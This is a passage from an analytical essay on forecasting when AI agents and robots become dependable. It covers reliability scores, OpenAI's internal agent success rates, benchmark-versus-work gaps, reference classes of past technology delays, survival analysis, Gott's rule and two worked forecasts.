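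The overall reliability score depends even more on the researchers' choices. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is the average of how reliably the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources. Outcome consistency therefore makes up a ninth of the total. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only about 0.04. Whether an agent takes the same steps every time may matter to an auditor, but not to a customer waiting for a refund.

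The nearly flat overall score is thus weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears. But outcome consistency also did not improve reliably across both tests, so the finding does not depend entirely on how the score was weighted. The finding may not hold for current models, because the newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but none from the GPT-6 generation.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though recent models broke the rules much less often. A forecaster should set a separate standard for such errors. If a company can accept one unresolved request in 20 but only one wrong refund in 1,000, it needs 1.3 nines of reliability for requests and three for refunds. The refund standard may well determine when the agent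 is dependable enough to use.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, estimated how often agents succeed at the work the company's researchers actually give them, rather than at tasks prepared for a test. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

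A second OpenAI report, on 18 November, counted only successes without human help. From March to October, agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The kind of work made an even bigger difference. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for running and serving models. This 54-percentage-point gap is more than twice the seven-month gain in either length band. A buyer can therefore infer very little about how an agent will do on a particular kind of work from knowing only that it completes about half of its three-hour tasks.

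The classifier may also mislabel some outcomes, and the September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those tasks were failures, the true success rates were lower than reported.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is compatible with an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day, because an intern has a supervisor. In March, agents completed 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If the September finding about interventions also applied then, they would have completed more than 26% of these tasks, counting those completed with help.

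In another OpenAI project, coding agents investigated more than 1,700 cases in which ChatGPT had become slower and found the cause of over 600, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026). About 400 of those cases led to a proposed fix, but only about 15 of the proposals, or 4%, went into service exactly as the agent had written them. This share is a fair measure of how often the agents' work needed no human changes, but it underestimates how often they were right. About 50 other fixes that engineers shipped drew on the agents' suggestions or matched them, and engineers may have rejected some good fixes or rewritten them for minor reasons.

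### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like these discredit forecasts based on METR's trend. He took the scores of OpenAI's and Google's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converted them into METR time horizons. At an 80% success rate, these horizons were 33 times as long as the one he estimated from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

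Naam also compared the internal horizons with that of the best model from any company on 1 September, for which the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam added that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

The horizons below are a rough check based on the published success rates. They come from drawing METR's logistic curve through two points, one for each length band, placed at the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

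| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 would give a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours, slightly below the 7 to 10 hours that METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives for GPT-6 Astra. The conversion from ECI is therefore probably not the main cause of the gap.

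Naam's claim about slow growth is less secure. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. But the 80% figure comes from extending a curve down to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice the actual estimate, even though the agents had done worse. Testing agents on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate.

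### Have the tasks become harder?

If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate progress. There is good evidence that people are delegating more ambitious tasks. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found the same trend among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The share who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

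OpenAI's length bands partly correct for this, because they compare March and October tasks that take a person about the same time. The objection holds only if tasks of the same length became harder for agents, perhaps because researchers first delegated well-defined tasks and later messier ones. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out the opposite possibility, that researchers learned which tasks to give agents, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. Running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks.

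Changes in delegation between March and October can explain why the gap between benchmarks and work changed over that period, but not why it was already large in March.

### Impossible tasks

Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible as stated, for example because a file is missing or the request is contradictory. Like broken tasks in a benchmark, these limit the success rate an agent can reach.

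If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible and OpenAI left them out, October's success rates would rise from 46% to 57.5% and from 35% to about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. A similar correction would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, but it could be substantial. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken, even though its makers prepared them for testing. METR's tasks may include broken ones too, in which case correcting only OpenAI's results would make the gap look smaller than it is. A researcher may also make a badly stated task doable by answering questions, though OpenAI would then no longer count it as completed without help.

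For a buyer, an impossible request is a different problem from an unreliable agent. The agent should recognise such a request and stop, and a 99% reliability standard should count stopping as a success.

### Differences between companies

Anthropic's agents may be further ahead in real work than OpenAI's or Google's. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This estimate cannot be compared with OpenAI's rate of unaided success.

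Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, doubts that the companies differ so much. If AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, it should also be doing so at OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher has nearly levelled off while agent use has soared. A shortage of computing power could also explain this, so the number of experiments is weak evidence about how well the agents work.

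The objection also applies to only one of Naam's comparisons. Naam got the ratio of 133 by comparing the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal work, so a lead by Anthropic could help explain it. Such a lead would not affect the ratio of 33, for which Naam used the ECI scores of OpenAI's own models.

### Whose hours?

Differences in whose time is measured may also explain much of the gap. METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to the code take, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI defines its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, one of OpenAI's hours corresponds to 5 to 18 of METR's, and the ratio of 33 falls to between about 2 and 7. A moderate share of impossible tasks could then account for the rest of the gap.

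That would make METR's measurements defensible, but a manager who used them carelessly could still forecast wrongly. The manager's staff usually know their own code, so a job that takes one of them 20 minutes may be a task of two to six hours on METR's scale. The manager has to look up the agent's success rate at that longer length.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Automated tests also miss faults that matter in use. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a review. Current agents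 that could do so would presumably do better.

If half of the passing changes were still unacceptable, an agent that passed the tests 99% of the time would produce acceptable work only about half the time. It would appear to meet a 99% standard but fall 1.7 nines short of it. Further gains on the same tests would not show whether that gap was closing, because the score could rise by at most one percentage point.

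The same problem may affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and AI companies can therefore train models by trial and reward. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR found that Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI notes that these gains, too, may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

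No test suite can easily score an agent's judgement about what to work on. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote, which may reflect what researchers asked for as much as what agents could do. METR has also acknowledged the difficulty of measurement, and the full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

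### Adding the gap to the delay

Let g be the ratio between an agent's horizon on a benchmark and its horizon in the work a buyer cares about, both measured at the same success rate. The work horizon reaches a given length only after the benchmark horizon has grown to g times that length. If g stays constant, the time from 50% success on the benchmark to a success rate of p in real work is

delay = D × [log₂(T_50/T_p) + log₂ g]

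where D is again the doubling time and T_50/T_p comes from the benchmark's success curve. The second term is the correction for real work.

| g | What it assumes | Months added at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI's hours are 18 times as demanding as METR's | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | They are 5 times as demanding | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | A fifth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible | 13 | 25 |
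| 33 | Naam's ratio needs no correction | 18 | 35 |

With Naam's full ratio, the central estimate for going from 50% to 99% rises from 29 months to about 47. A forecaster who measures tasks by how long experienced staff take should start near 47 months and shorten the estimate if many of the failures turn out to be impossible requests. One who measures tasks by how long a new contractor takes should add less to the 29 months, probably 4 to 10 months.

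These additions already cover many of the reasons real work is harder than a test. OpenAI's figures count only unaided successes on the tasks people delegated, so adding another year for human interventions would count the same problem twice. The additions do not cover work that OpenAI's researchers chose not to delegate, where agents would probably do worse. They may also miss poor-quality work, because OpenAI's classifier could accept code that a maintainer would reject.

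Requiring higher quality can add years to a forecast. If recent trends continue, Mertens and Thompson, of MIT, project that language models will complete most text-related tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. They expect near-perfect success at that quality, or similar success rates at a higher quality, to take several more years.

The formula also fails if g keeps growing. If horizons in real work double every five months, as OpenAI's two length bands suggest for 50% success, the 29 months become 41 before any correction for the initial gap. A company with its own records can avoid estimating g by measuring success on the jobs it plans to hand over. It should sort them by type, repeat some and count every intervention.

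## Building a reference class from past delays

The delays in the six cases range from nine months to more than 72 years, so a forecast depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses. The table lists one use from each case. If any of a case's uses have become dependable, the table lists the first that did.

| Case | First demonstration | Dependable use | Required success rate | Delay | Cost of a failure | Ease of checking | Success rate known early? |
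|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1954 | Canadian weather bulletins, 1977 | Accepted sentences need no revision | 23 years | Low | Needs a bilingual reader | No |
| Driverless cars | 2010 | Public rides in part of Phoenix, 2020 | Above 99.99% of drives | 10 years | Possible deaths | Takes millions of miles | No |
| Weather forecasting | 2022 | ECMWF's daily service, 2025 | Smaller errors than the physical model's | 3 years | High, but the old model still runs | Easy, on past weather | Yes |
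| Mathematical proof | January 2026 | Checked proofs for some problems on a long list, October 2026 | About 1% of attempts | 9 months | The price of an attempt | Easy, in Lean | Yes |
| Agents on two-hour software tasks | 2025 | Not yet | 99% | More than 1 year | From wasted time to lost data | Tests miss many faults | Yes |
| Customer-service agents | 2024 | Not yet | 99% of requests, 99.9% of refunds | More than 2 years | A wrong refund | Easy in a test, harder in use | Yes |

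Several entries are judgements, and the one for mathematics is the most debatable. The delay would be two and a quarter years if counted from the contest medal of July 2024, and mathematicians still can't count on getting a particular open problem solved.

Results were easy to check in the two cases with short delays, weather forecasting and mathematics. The harm a failure could do is less closely related to the length of the delay. A badly translated weather bulletin did little harm, yet dependable translation of bulletins took 23 years, while dependable weather forecasting took three, even though a wrong forecast can kill people. The success rate was measured early in both of the cases with short delays, but also in the two software cases that have not yet reached dependability, so measuring a system is not enough to make it dependable.

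Four finished cases can't prove much. If two of the four happen to share a feature that has nothing to do with delay, there is still a one-in-three chance that it perfectly separates the two shortest delays from the two longest. With three such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 70%. The short delays are also the recent ones, so faster computers and better methods could explain them just as well as easy checking. The cases are also famous rather than randomly chosen, which probably favours spectacular successes and notorious waits over ordinary outcomes.

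### Larger samples

Researchers have collected bigger sets of delays, each with its own rule for what to include and when to start and stop the clock.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, searched the literature and chose 13 products with good enough records, from the car to solar panels. They deliberately left out failures. They measured the time from the first laboratory test until use reached 20% of its peak. This took from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car, with a median of 32. The median was 27 years for products that replaced an existing one, 35.5 for consumer products that needed a new market, and 43 for ways of generating electricity, though each group had only four or five products.

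These figures measure popularity more than reliability. The car took 69 years because the number of cars in the United States was still growing in 2014, which kept raising the 20% mark. The country passed that mark in 1954, long after drivers had come to rely on their cars. The time from invention to first sale is closer to the delay a forecaster wants. Its median was 18 years, with a range of 5 to 37.

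In *Innovations' Origins*, Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009) followed 29 radical innovations from initial concept to mass market and found that this took at least 50 years on average. They measured from an even earlier point, the idea itself, and included only innovations that reached the market. An average without a spread can't give an interval, and a few very long delays can raise it. They also found that 76% of the firms that first sold an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market, so a technology may arrive on schedule from a different company than the one that demonstrated it.

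### Technology readiness levels

A third kind of data comes from NASA, which rates how mature a technology is on a scale of *technology readiness levels*. The scale had seven levels when NASA introduced it in the 1980s and has had nine since 1995, according to the National Academies Press.

| Level | What has happened | Median years to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principle | 1.0 |
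| 2 | They have formulated an application | 1.0 |
| 3 | Experiments or analysis support the critical function | 1.0 |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | 1.0 |
| 5 | Components work in a realistic environment | 1.0 |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic environment | 1.25 |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real one (for NASA, space) | 1.35 |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | 1.0 |
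| 9 | The system has proved itself in actual missions | |

The medians come from records of 19 aeronautical technologies, reprinted and analysed in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014). NASA researchers gathered the records in the 1990s by interviewing staff, who sometimes could not remember exact dates. Twelve of the technologies had reached level 9, and the records for the other seven go only up to level 6.

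On this scale, level 6 is closest to a public demonstration and level 9 to dependable use. People generally expect NASA to hand a technology over to industry at level 6, according to Banke, a writer for the agency. The twelve technologies took between 1.3 and 19 years to get from level 6 to level 9, with a median of 5.4 years. The medians for the three steps add up to only 3.6 years, because many technologies were held up at one step. The supercritical wing, for example, took one year for the first step, 12 years for the second and one year for the third. A forecaster who adds up the typical length of each step will therefore tend to predict too early a date.

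Fast progress before a demonstration is also a poor guide to progress after it. El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through the first few steps tended to stay quick up to level 5, but this early speed did not help predict a short wait after level 6. They suggest that the handover from laboratory to manufacturer may be the reason.

They also report that the standard deviation of the remaining time falls from more than ten years to 5.6 at level 6, the prototype stage. Nearly all of that drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor aircraft, which spent 22 years between levels 5 and 6. Without it, the standard deviation falls only from 4.6 to 4.4 years, so in these data reaching level 6 brings the expected date closer but barely narrows the range.

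Some evidence suggests that these times also apply outside aerospace. In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) compared them with projects for stabilising leftover nuclear weapons material and concluded that the two fields take very similar times. But the nuclear projects used a different maturity scale. The researchers tried 33 ways of converting it and judged them partly by how well the results matched NASA's, so some of the similarity may come from the choice of conversion. A single consumer example also fits. According to a timeline published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, Ford's voice controls reached level 6 or 7 in 1993 and appeared in Jaguars of the 1999 model year.

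### From a list of delays to an interval

Delays cannot be negative, and a few are very long, so their distribution has a long right tail. Taking logarithms usually makes it more symmetrical. El-Khoury and Kenley did the same with the NASA times. If the logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution, and the new case resembles the old ones, the interval for the next delay is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

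Here n is the number of past cases, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The mean is also that of the logarithms. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because a few cases give only a rough estimate of s. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for variation between cases, and the 1/n for uncertainty about the mean.

The four finished cases in the first table took 23, 10, 3 and 0.75 years. Their natural logarithms are 3.14, 2.30, 1.10 and −0.29, with a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49. For an 80% interval with four cases, t is 1.64. The half-width is 1.64 × 1.49 × √1.25, or 2.73, so the interval runs from −1.17 to 4.29 on the logarithmic scale, or from about four months to 73 years.

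| Past cases | Number | Middle of the interval | 80% interval for the next delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four finished cases | 4 | 4.8 years | 4 months to 73 years |
| The same, with mathematics counted from July 2024 | 4 | 6.3 years | 10 months to 45 years |
| The same four, with web-page gist (57 years) in place of weather bulletins | 4 | 6.0 years | 2 months to 173 years |
| NASA technologies, level 6 to level 9 | 12 | 5.0 years | 1.4 to 19 years |
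| Gross and colleagues, invention to 20% of peak use, without LED lights | 12 | 35 years | 21 to 60 years |

An interval of four months to 73 years is useless for planning, though it does show that the six cases don't point to a particular decade. Changing one debatable date moves the upper end by decades. Adding more cases that vary this much would narrow the interval, but if s stayed at 1.49, even an unlimited number would leave it at about eight months to 32 years. To narrow it much further, a forecaster needs cases that resemble each other and the new one.

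Gross and colleagues' interval is the narrowest in the table relative to its middle, but it is probably the worst for a software forecast. It would have missed weather forecasting, driverless taxis in Phoenix and mathematical proof. Its narrowness reflects 12 successes measured from invention to mass use, and the formula does not adjust for the forecaster asking about something else. The NASA interval uses better start and end points.

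### Cases that have not finished

The calculation above left out the two software cases because they are not yet dependable, so their full delays are unknown. Leaving them out biases the result toward short delays, since cases still waiting are more likely to be slow ones. Statisticians call these cases *censored*. The *Kaplan-Meier* method includes them by using the fact that their delays are longer than the time waited so far. At each delay where a case finished, the method divides the number that finished by the number still waiting just before, and reduces the share not yet dependable by that fraction.

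| Years since demonstration | Cases still waiting | Case that finished | Share still not dependable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | Mathematical proof | 5/6 = 83% |
| 3 | 3 | Weather forecasting | 83% × 2/3 = 56% |
| 10 | 2 | Driverless cars | 56% × 1/2 = 28% |
| 23 | 1 | Machine translation | 0% |

The software cases are among the six counted at nine months, but they drop out before three years because nobody has observed them for that long. The estimated median, where the share first falls to half or below, is ten years. The median of the four finished cases alone is between three and ten years. The share ends at 0% only because the longest case on the list finished.

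In the data of Gross and colleagues, for example, LED lights had not reached 20% of their peak use after 24 years, but the published median of 32 years counts them as if they had. Dropping them raises the median to 35.5 years, and treating them as censored raises it to 39. With so few products, the estimate is unstable. The share that had not reached 20% after 32 years was 51%, just above the half that defines the median.

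The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that cases no longer observed had the same prospects as those still under observation. That is reasonable for a recent demonstration but wrong for an abandoned project, such as Argo AI's self-driving cars. A forecaster should count abandoned projects separately, as part of the probability that the capability never becomes dependable.

A sample made up only of successes can't be used to estimate the probability that a demonstrated technology never reaches regular use. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that their data leave out projects that sponsors abandoned early. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready For Prime* describes three technologies that reached technology readiness level 6 but never made it onto a new aircraft: drag-reducing grooves called riblets, coatings that shed insects, and active control of airflow. The prototypes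 worked, but problems with maintenance, wear or certification prevented their adoption.

A better selection rule is to list projects at the start and follow them all. Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, did this for 18 projects that DARPA began in 1991. By 2001, 12 had led to something the armed forces had fielded or adopted in a major development programme, and the other six had failed or were still pending. This may overstate DARPA's success rate, since the agency paid for the study and half of the projects were consortia with industry or programmes meant to insert a technology into existing equipment. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. One of the failed projects worked technically, cutting the price of diamond for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to under $1, but the armed forces would have had to redesign their equipment to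 use it.

If a third of the technologies that reach level 6 never arrive and the rest follow the NASA delays, the median wait doubles from five years to about ten, and the chance of arrival within 19 years falls from 90% to 60%. A third may be too high, because DARPA's projects started before there was a prototype, but leaving out the failures means assuming that every technology eventually arrives.

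### Gott's rule

Some capabilities have no good reference class. For these the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offers a rule that needs only the time already elapsed. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, used it to put limits on the lifetime of the human species, but it works for any wait. If T years have passed since the demonstration, the chance that the capability is still not dependable after t more is

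T / (T + t)

The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the demonstration and the day the capability becomes dependable. If the demonstration was T years ago, there is a 50% chance that the wait is less than half over, which would leave more than T years to go. An 80% interval for the remaining time runs from T/9 to 9T.

About 73 years have passed since 1954 without dependable legal and medical translation that needs no reviewer, so the rule gives a 50% chance that it will take at least 73 more and only a 10% chance that it will arrive within the next eight. Figure's bedroom video is about half a year old in December 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of dependable bedroom-tidying within six months and a 90% chance within four and a half years. Both forecasts are hard to believe. Translation has improved so much recently that its first decades shouldn't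 count as much as later ones, and a robot maker could hardly finish testing in six months.

Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's assumption supports a prediction only while the age of the wait is unknown. Once a forecaster knows the age, the right method is to take whatever distribution of total delays seemed reasonable beforehand and delete those shorter than the age. This gives Gott's formula only if the density of that distribution falls as one over the square of the delay, which implies that the process has no typical time scale, but most processes have one. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance, and Caves offered two-to-one odds, but Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random. All six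 dogs had died by 2008, well before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend a weaker version of Gott's rule. They argue that someone who knows nothing about geysers, and sees one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years, should expect the second to go on longer. They point out that Gott, too, lets data on durations override the rule. A forecaster with even a rough reference class should use it instead of the rule, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems.

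People usually ask when a capability will be dependable because they have just seen a video of it, so they are not asking at a random moment. This also makes the rule less safe for a new demonstration than for an old one that somebody comes across by chance.

Elapsed time still matters when there is a reference class. Customer-service agents have gone more than two years without becoming dependable. Three of the twelve NASA technologies went from level 6 to level 9 in less time than that, and the median for the other nine is 8.5 years. That leaves a median remaining wait of 6.5 years, compared with 5.4 for a technology that has just reached level 6. The time already elapsed makes a longer remaining wait likely, as Monton and Kierland would expect, but the increase is much smaller than doubling the elapsed time would suggest in an old case.

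### Slow machines or recent software?

For AI, the choice of reference class is mostly between physical technologies, where the delays lasted decades, and recent software, where they lasted months or a few years. These classes give such different answers that choosing between them can affect the forecast more than anything in the formulas.

The physical class is old enough that many of its delays have ended, including long ones. It also includes delays that better software does not remove, such as getting permission, cutting costs and training staff. But a company can copy a program to a million computers in a day, and much new software runs on machines its buyers already own. Gross and colleagues found that replacement products, which could use existing infrastructure, tended to spread faster than products for new markets. A coding agent resembles a replacement product in this respect, whereas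 a household robot needs factories and repair shops.

Delays in recent software cases look short partly because the slower capabilities are not yet dependable. Any capability first demonstrated in 2024 that had become dependable by December 2026 took less than three years. A forecaster who collects only finished examples from the past few years will find short delays even if most delays are long, so including censored cases, those not yet dependable, matters most for recent software.

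Another objection, from Erdil at Epoch AI, is that extrapolating from what AI already does misleads about tasks it cannot yet do. Among Erdil's examples is a 2012 forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. A year later Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged what computers could do by what programmers could write down as rules, just as deep learning was removing that limit. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output in ten years was based on the tasks exposed to existing language models. Erdil considers this kind of estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better" but far too low once the decade's other AI advances are included.

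Erdil's own estimate starts from the premise that computing power and data now match those of a human brain on most tasks, leaving only a good enough learning algorithm to be found. Erdil treats the computing needed to find one as equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what researchers have already used and an upper limit for what evolution could have used. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover about a fifth of that range. Halving this for doubts about the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by then, which Erdil thinks is too low because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit and the even distribution, and there is little evidence for either.

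This argument is mainly about when a first success will come, whereas the record of past delays covers the wait after one. But Erdil's examples also give a reason not to assume that one method will last for that whole wait. A forecaster who had extrapolated the progress of hand-written translation rules would have missed the gains from the statistical methods that replaced them.

The remaining work is a more useful guide to choosing a reference class than whether the technology counts as AI. If that work is to raise a success rate that a program can measure overnight, recent software cases with easily checked results are the better class, provided it includes the unfinished ones. If the work is to build hardware, collect rare failures in the real world or win a regulator's approval, the NASA technologies and driverless cars are better. A household robot belongs mostly in this second class,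 even though a neural network controls it.

A forecaster who cannot decide between reference classes should average their probabilities, not their dates. The NASA delays give about a 30% chance of dependability within three years, before allowing for failures. Suppose a set of software cases gives 70%. Weighting the two classes equally gives 50%, and giving the software cases twice the weight gives 57%. Writing down the weights lets other people see where they disagree. A measured trend, where one exists, can narrow the result.

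## Two forecasts worked through

A forecaster can estimate when a capability will become dependable from only a video, or from two measured success rates. The second forecast needs fewer guesses, but both depend mostly on how fast reliability improves.

### One video of a tidied bedroom

Figure's bedroom video, which was public by 26 May 2026, did not include the number of attempts. This forecast starts from that date and uses nothing Figure published later.

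"When will robots be able to tidy a bedroom?" is too vague for two people to agree on the answer. A better question is when any company's robots will first tidy at least 99 of 100 bedrooms, each in a different home they have never seen, with nobody controlling or rescuing them. The rules should define "tidy" (bed made, clothes put away and rubbish in the bin within half an hour) and require the company to announce the 100 attempts before starting. Otherwise it could repeat the test and publish only the best result. A system that succeeds 98% of the time has a 40% chance of passing a single test, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of two.

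The inputs below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in new homes today | 10%, 40% or 80%, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% | The video is compatible with about 10% to 96% in the filmed room, and new homes are harder |
| Years per nine | Median 2.5, 80% interval 1 to 6.25 | About 1 to 1.7 for software agents, 1.7 to 2.5 for Tesla, 3.6 for Waymo |
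| Time for testing | Half a year | Finding 100 homes and running the trials; the question ignores price and permission |
| Reference class | Median 5 years, 80% interval 1.4 to 19 | NASA technologies, from working prototype to proven use |
| Chance of never | 15% | A third of DARPA's projects had failed or were still pending after ten years, but here any company can succeed |

Success by 26 May 2031, five years after the video, allows 4.5 years for improvement because testing takes half a year. Robots that start at 40% are 1.78 nines short of 99%, so they get there in time if each nine takes less than 2.53 years. The chance of that is 51% if the logarithm of the years per nine follows a normal distribution. It is 45% for robots that start at 10% and 68% for robots that start at 80%, so the weighted average chance of success by the deadline is 54%.

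The NASA delays give 50% for the same date. With no measured trend for these robots, the forecaster has little reason to trust one method over the other and can average the two to get 52%. Multiplying by 0.85, to allow for the possibility that the robots never do the task dependably, gives a final probability of 44%. Repeating the calculation for other dates gives the whole forecast.

| Method | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
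|---|---|---|---|
| Wait formula, if it ever happens | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 | Mid-2037 |
| NASA delays, if it ever happens | Late 2027 | Mid-2031 | 2045 |
| Equal weights, if it ever happens | Early 2028 | Early 2031 | 2040 |
| Equal weights, with a 15% chance of never | Spring 2028 | Early 2032 | None |

The last row has no 90% date because the chance that the event never happens is too high. The forecaster can instead give a 10% chance that it happens before spring 2028, a 65% chance that it happens between then and mid-2039, and a 25% chance that it happens later or never.

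To find out which input matters most, the forecaster can try a low and a high value for each one while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Values tried | Median wait, including the chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate today | 80% and 10% | 5.0 and 6.2 years |
| Years per nine | 1 and 6.25 | 2.5 and 11.6 years |
| Time for testing | 3 months and 2 years | 5.6 and 6.7 years |
| Weight on the NASA delays | None and all | 5.4 and 6.2 years |
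| Chance of never | 5% and 33% | 5.1 and 8.3 years |

Changing the pace of improvement moves the median by nine years, while changing today's success rate moves it by little more than one year. A robot that works 80% of the time is only 0.65 of a nine ahead of one that works 10% of the time. That gap is small partly because of a weakness in counting by nines, which counts a rise from 1% to 10% as just 0.04 of a nine, although it may be as hard to engineer as a rise from 90% to 99%.

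A single set of trials, like Figure's in September, doesn't improve the forecast much. Replacing the guesses with the measured 56%, and counting improvement from 17 September, moves the median about six weeks later. The trials covered single chores, so the rate for the whole bedroom routine may be lower. A second set of trials would help much more. If the robots reached 78% in similar homes by March 2027, they would have halved their failures in six months, a pace of 1.7 years per nine. If they reached the 95% that Koetsier asked about, the pace would be about six months per nine, and they could pass the 99-in-100 test around the start of 2028.

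### Agents at 23%, then 46%

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published two comparable measurements of its software agents. The agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46% in October.

A straight line through these percentages rises by 3.3 points a month and passes 100% in early 2028, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by converting each success rate p to *log-odds*:

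log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. A rise from 1% to 10% adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 90% to 99%. At high success rates, each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 2.3.

The March figure is ln(0.23/0.77), or −1.208, and the October figure is ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.160. The gain is 1.048 in seven months, or 0.150 a month. A success rate of 95% has log-odds of 2.944, so a straight line reaches it in

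(2.944 + 0.160) / 0.150 ≈ 21 months

from October, in July 2028. It reaches 99%, with log-odds of 4.595, after about 32 months, in June 2029.

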